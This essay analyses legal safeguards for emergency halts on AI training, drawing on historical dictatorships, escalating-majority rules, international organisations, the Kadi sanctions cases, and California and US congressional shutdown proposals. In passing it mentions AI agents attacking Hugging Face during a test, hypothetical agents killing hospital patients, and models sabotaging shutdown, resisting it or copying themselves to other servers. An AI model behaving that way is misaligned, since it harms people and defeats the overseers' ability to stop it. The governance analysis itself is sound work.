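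Rome's system of temporary dictatorship worked for roughly three centuries, although no court could remove a dictator who overstayed. It probably lasted partly because the Senate and the consuls remained in office and a dictator usually had no army loyal to him personally. Sulla had such an army when he became dictator in 82 BC, with no time limit and the task of rewriting the laws. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. A six-month limit on an AI authority would likewise depend on governments keeping the means to resume control.

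Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who later joined the Nazi Party, distinguished two kinds of dictatorship in a 1921 book. A commissarial dictator suspends the law to restore the existing order, then leaves. A sovereign dictator uses the emergency to found a new order, and so recognises no earlier rule about when to stop. Hitler's rule soon became an example of the second kind. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let his government make laws without parliament for four years. A parliament with no opposition members renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The act's sunset clause did not restrain him because he controlled the body that had to vote on renewal.

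Schmitt's distinction is awkward to apply to AI, because restoring the old order would bring back the rules under which the accident happened. Someone has to write better rules, but it should not be the emergency authority, which could give itself a permanent role. Governments could negotiate the new rules separately while the authority only enforced the halt.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring larger legislative majorities to extend emergency powers the longer they last. After a terrorist attack, the government could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then authorise emergency powers for two months. Extending them for another two months would require 60% of the vote, the two months after that 70%, and every later period 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple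 majority for the first extension of a state of emergency and 60% for later ones.

For an AI treaty with 40 members, Ackerman's scale would work like this:

| Period of the halt | Majority required | Votes needed | Members who could end it by not voting for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | More than half | 21 | 20 |
| Months 3–4 | 60% | 24 | 17 |
| Months 5–6 | 70% | 28 | 13 |
| Each later two months | 80% | 32 | 9 |

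The idea is that almost everybody supports emergency powers just after a disaster, but only a continuing danger keeps that support together. The Patriot Act, which expanded American surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, fits this pattern. The House of Representatives passed it in October 2001 by 357 votes to 66, or 84%. In December 2005 the House approved a renewal by only 251 votes to 174, or 59%, just short of the lowest of Ackerman's higher majorities. The renewal needed only a simple majority, and it made 14 of the act's 16 temporary powers permanent. (A higher requirement might of course have led the bill's supporters to offer a compromise.)

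But rising majorities make sense only if the case for emergency powers weakens with time. If copies of a dangerous model were still spreading in the seventh month, nine of the 40 members could end the halt, perhaps in return for favours from a country that wanted to resume training. Rising majorities also would not restrain a country with a veto. They therefore suit a general halt on new training better than the search for an escaped model.

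### When international organisations keep crisis powers

International organisations do not always keep the powers they take in a crisis. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen examined six cases from the Security Council, the World Health Organization and the European Union. He calls the outcome a ratchet when exceptional powers become normal, and a rollback when opponents reverse or contain them.

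He argues that the outcome depends on a dispute about proportionality. The organisation and its supporters claim that its powers were necessary and no greater than the crisis required, while critics claim that they were excessive. If the supporters are more convincing, states accept the powers or write them into law. If the critics are more convincing, the organisation has to give up some of its powers or accept new limits.

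During the 2003 SARS outbreak, the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against travel to places such as Hong Kong and Toronto, although its rules gave it no clear authority to do so. The outbreak ended within months and most governments thought WHO had acted well, so they included such powers in the International Health Regulations of 2005. In 2009, however, WHO declared an H1N1 influenza pandemic that turned out to be milder than many had feared, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger and hiding its advisers' ties to drug companies. WHO later loosened the link between its global alerts and the measures countries should take.

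During the euro crisis, the European Central Bank promised in 2012 to buy the bonds of troubled governments if necessary. Opponents argued that the bank had exceeded its mandate, but the EU's Court of Justice found the programme proportionate in 2015. The ruling made similar measures easier to defend later.

Kreuder-Sonnen also tested whether the outcome depended on an organisation's formal rules or on which states were powerful, and found that the argument over proportionality explained his cases better. The evidence is limited because he studied only six cases and it is hard to judge who won an argument without looking at what happened next. Still, it suggests that a sunset clause will not be enough if the authority can keep its evidence secret, because critics can hardly show that a measure is excessive without knowing what danger it is meant to prevent.

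A successful halt would also be the hardest to roll back. If no second accident occurred, the authority could take credit and ask to keep its powers, even if the halt had made no difference. WHO similarly benefited from its response to SARS.

### The terrorist blacklist

The Security Council's sanctions on suspected terrorists show how courts can limit an international body that they cannot directly overrule. In October 2001 a committee of the Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people associated with al-Qaeda. Every state had to freeze his assets. The committee did not give him a hearing or show him the evidence.

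Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU regulation that froze his money in Europe. The European Court of Justice ruled in his favour on 3 September 2008. It said it was reviewing only the EU's regulation, and that even a regulation carrying out a Security Council resolution had to respect fundamental rights. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to be heard, to effective judicial review and to property. The court let the freeze continue for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

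The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and put him back on its list. He sued again and won in 2010, and the EU lost its final appeal in 2013.

These cases meant that European governments might have to choose between disobeying the Security Council and disobeying their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to review removal requests from people on the list. At first she could only report to the committee, where any one of the 15 members could keep a name on the list. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone, that person comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case.

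The 2011 change is a good model for an AI authority because it reversed the default but formally left the final decision with governments. Most people and organisations whose cases the Ombudsperson has completed have come off the list. But the office covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, depends on governments for secret evidence, and cannot award compensation. Several Ombudspersons have complained that their contracts did not protect their independence.

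The slowness of appeals is a bigger problem. Kadi spent 11 years on the UN sanctions list, whereas a halt might last three months. Even if a company's appeal took a tenth as long, the halt would be over before the company got a decision.

Rulings like *Kadi* could also end a halt. If an American court suspended the order implementing the halt in the United States, American companies could resume training while Chinese companies were still barred from doing so. China would then have little reason to keep its own companies from training. An international review body would reduce this risk if its hearings were fair enough for national courts to trust.

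### California's emergency shutdown

The most detailed recent rules for AI emergencies are in American proposals that would give officials power over companies in their own jurisdiction. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

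UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* outlines the procedure:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control.
- The order would take effect at once, while the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction.
- Officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that removed the threat.
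- They would have to rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed.
- The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

It is sensible to make orders take effect immediately while allowing courts to block them by injunction. A developer cannot use a lawsuit to keep a dangerous model running, and officials have a reason to prepare their case properly. The weakness is that rescission depends on somebody deciding that the danger has passed. Neither outlet mentions a date on which an order would expire automatically.

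The evidence standard could also be too strict in the first hours of an emergency. Even OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, officials will find it harder to prove both that a danger exists and that it has ended.

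The panel's recommendations are meant to make the evidence more independent. A METR employee told the California Senate in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. The panel therefore suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead. Developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, independent testers would check this regularly, including whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The panel acknowledges that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, and it treats a full shutdown as a last resort.

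None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### The bills in Congress

Two bills from July 2026 would give similar powers to the federal government, and both regained attention in November after Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the more detailed one, the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, July 2026). It would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

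The act defines a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It sets a lower standard of evidence for a short order than for a longer one:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Preliminary determination | Full written finding, with facts and reasons |
| Warning to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | A provisional order is already in force |
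| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days |
| Repetition | Only on materially different facts | Any number of renewals of up to 90 days, each with a new finding |

Every order would have to list the conditions for ending it. The secretary would have to rescind the order when those conditions were met or the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to rescind it. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. These rules would give developers much more protection than Anthropic had in June, when the Commerce Department sent it an unpublished letter. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A government could still avoid these rules by claiming a different reason, such as espionage.

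A developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Because the secretary would also make the final decision after the hearing, the court would provide the first independent review.

The act sets no limit on renewals, and the secretary alone would decide on each one, without a vote in Congress. A provisional order and a final one could last 135 days in total, and three renewals would extend this to 405 days. By then, Ackerman's scale would have required 80% support in Congress.

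Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the act and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. According to her summary dated 19 November, the rewritten act would let states keep stricter laws, which the July version would have overridden in areas such as audits and incident reporting. She had not published new bill text by 26 November, so it was unclear whether the emergency powers would change.

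The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to restrict or shut down AI systems. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists its triggers, which include a model sabotaging a shutdown order and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Officials would have to match their response to the danger. They could limit access or computing power, or disable one capability, before shutting the whole system down. The company would carry out the order and preserve the model's weights and records, and officials could inspect its sites to check that it had complied.

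These graduated steps are the bill's best feature, but its definitions leave a large gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before new members take their seats in January. Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and he could veto either bill.

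### Which safeguards would work between states

Fixed expiry dates are the easiest of these safeguards to use internationally, because they don't require a court or agreement about the danger. The date should appear in each country's law as well as in the treaty. Otherwise a government could keep restricting an unpopular company after the international halt ended.

The FRONTIER Act's two standards of evidence would also work well between states. A preliminary finding could justify a halt of a few days, while a halt of months would require a full finding. Written reasons are also practical, provided governments can remove technical details that would help someone repeat the accident.

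A rule requiring the least restrictive measure is harder to apply internationally. California could ask a company to disable one agent and then check that it had done so. International inspectors who could not tell training from inference might have to switch off a whole data centre. The rule would become more useful as verification tools improved.

Independent review is the hardest limit to establish because no existing court has the authority to conduct it. States would have to create a tribunal in the treaty and agree in advance to obey it. The United States and China might accept this if the tribunal could exempt a particular company or award compensation but could not end the halt as a whole.

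### A 90-day halt

Suppose that 30 countries, including the United States and China, have already signed a treaty with these safeguards. AI agents made by an American company then disable hospital computers in several countries, and 200 people die. Investigators do not know whether other companies' agents could do the same. The treaty allows a 90-day halt to large training runs under these rules:

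| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who declares the halt? | Nine experts, by at least six votes, for 7 days; then the member states for the other 83 |
| Who enforces it? | Each government, against companies on its own territory, while international inspectors check |
| Who may extend it? | The member states, at most twice, for 45 days each time |
| Who hears a company's appeal? | Three independent judges, within 7 days |
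| What happens to the data? | Inspectors destroy whatever the investigation and appeals do not need by day 120 |

The experts can act before the facts are clear because their decision lasts only a week. They have no part in enforcing the halt and gain nothing from prolonging it. On day 7 the halt ends unless at least 16 members, including the United States and China, vote to continue it. Both countries can therefore veto everything after the first week. They might refuse to go even that week without a veto, but a false alarm would delay the leader by only a week.

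Enforcing a halt would expose a gap in the American proposals. An order under the FRONTIER Act must name a developer and a model, and the secretary must find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The hospital attack might justify an order against the company responsible, but not against all its competitors. Congress would have to add a second ground for orders that lets the government carry out a halt under the treaty and expires on the same day as the halt.

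Extending the halt to day 135 takes 70% of the members, or 21 votes, and extending it again to day 180 takes 80%, or 24 votes. Both extensions also need the support of the United States and China, so either country can end the halt by refusing to extend it. The two cannot extend it alone, because any ten members can block the first extension and any seven can block the second. After day 180, governments that still want a halt have to negotiate a new agreement.

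For example, a Canadian company might be training a large weather model on 10,000 rented chips when inspectors stop the run because of its size. The company appeals, arguing that the model can only forecast the weather. The authority then has to prove that the halt covers the run. If the judges find that it does not, the company can resume training and claim compensation. At $2 per chip per hour, the rent would be about $3.4 million for seven lost days and about $43 million for 90 days. The treaty would need a fund to pay such claims.

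The company could still challenge Canada's order in a Canadian court. To avoid contradictory rulings, each country could send such cases to a single court, as the FRONTIER Act does. The treaty could also say that a national ruling in one company's favour does not release the others.

The data inspectors gather would be the hardest part to control. While enforcing the halt, they would see the location of data centres, records of training runs and perhaps some of the companies' code. They should examine as much as possible on site and take away only what the investigation needs. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of the agreement they propose.

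An auditor could confirm on day 120 that the authority had deleted its files, but could not rule out that someone had copied them. Inspectors would also remember what they had seen, and a rival company might hire them. The treaty could ban them from working for an AI developer for several years, and their own governments would have to enforce the ban.
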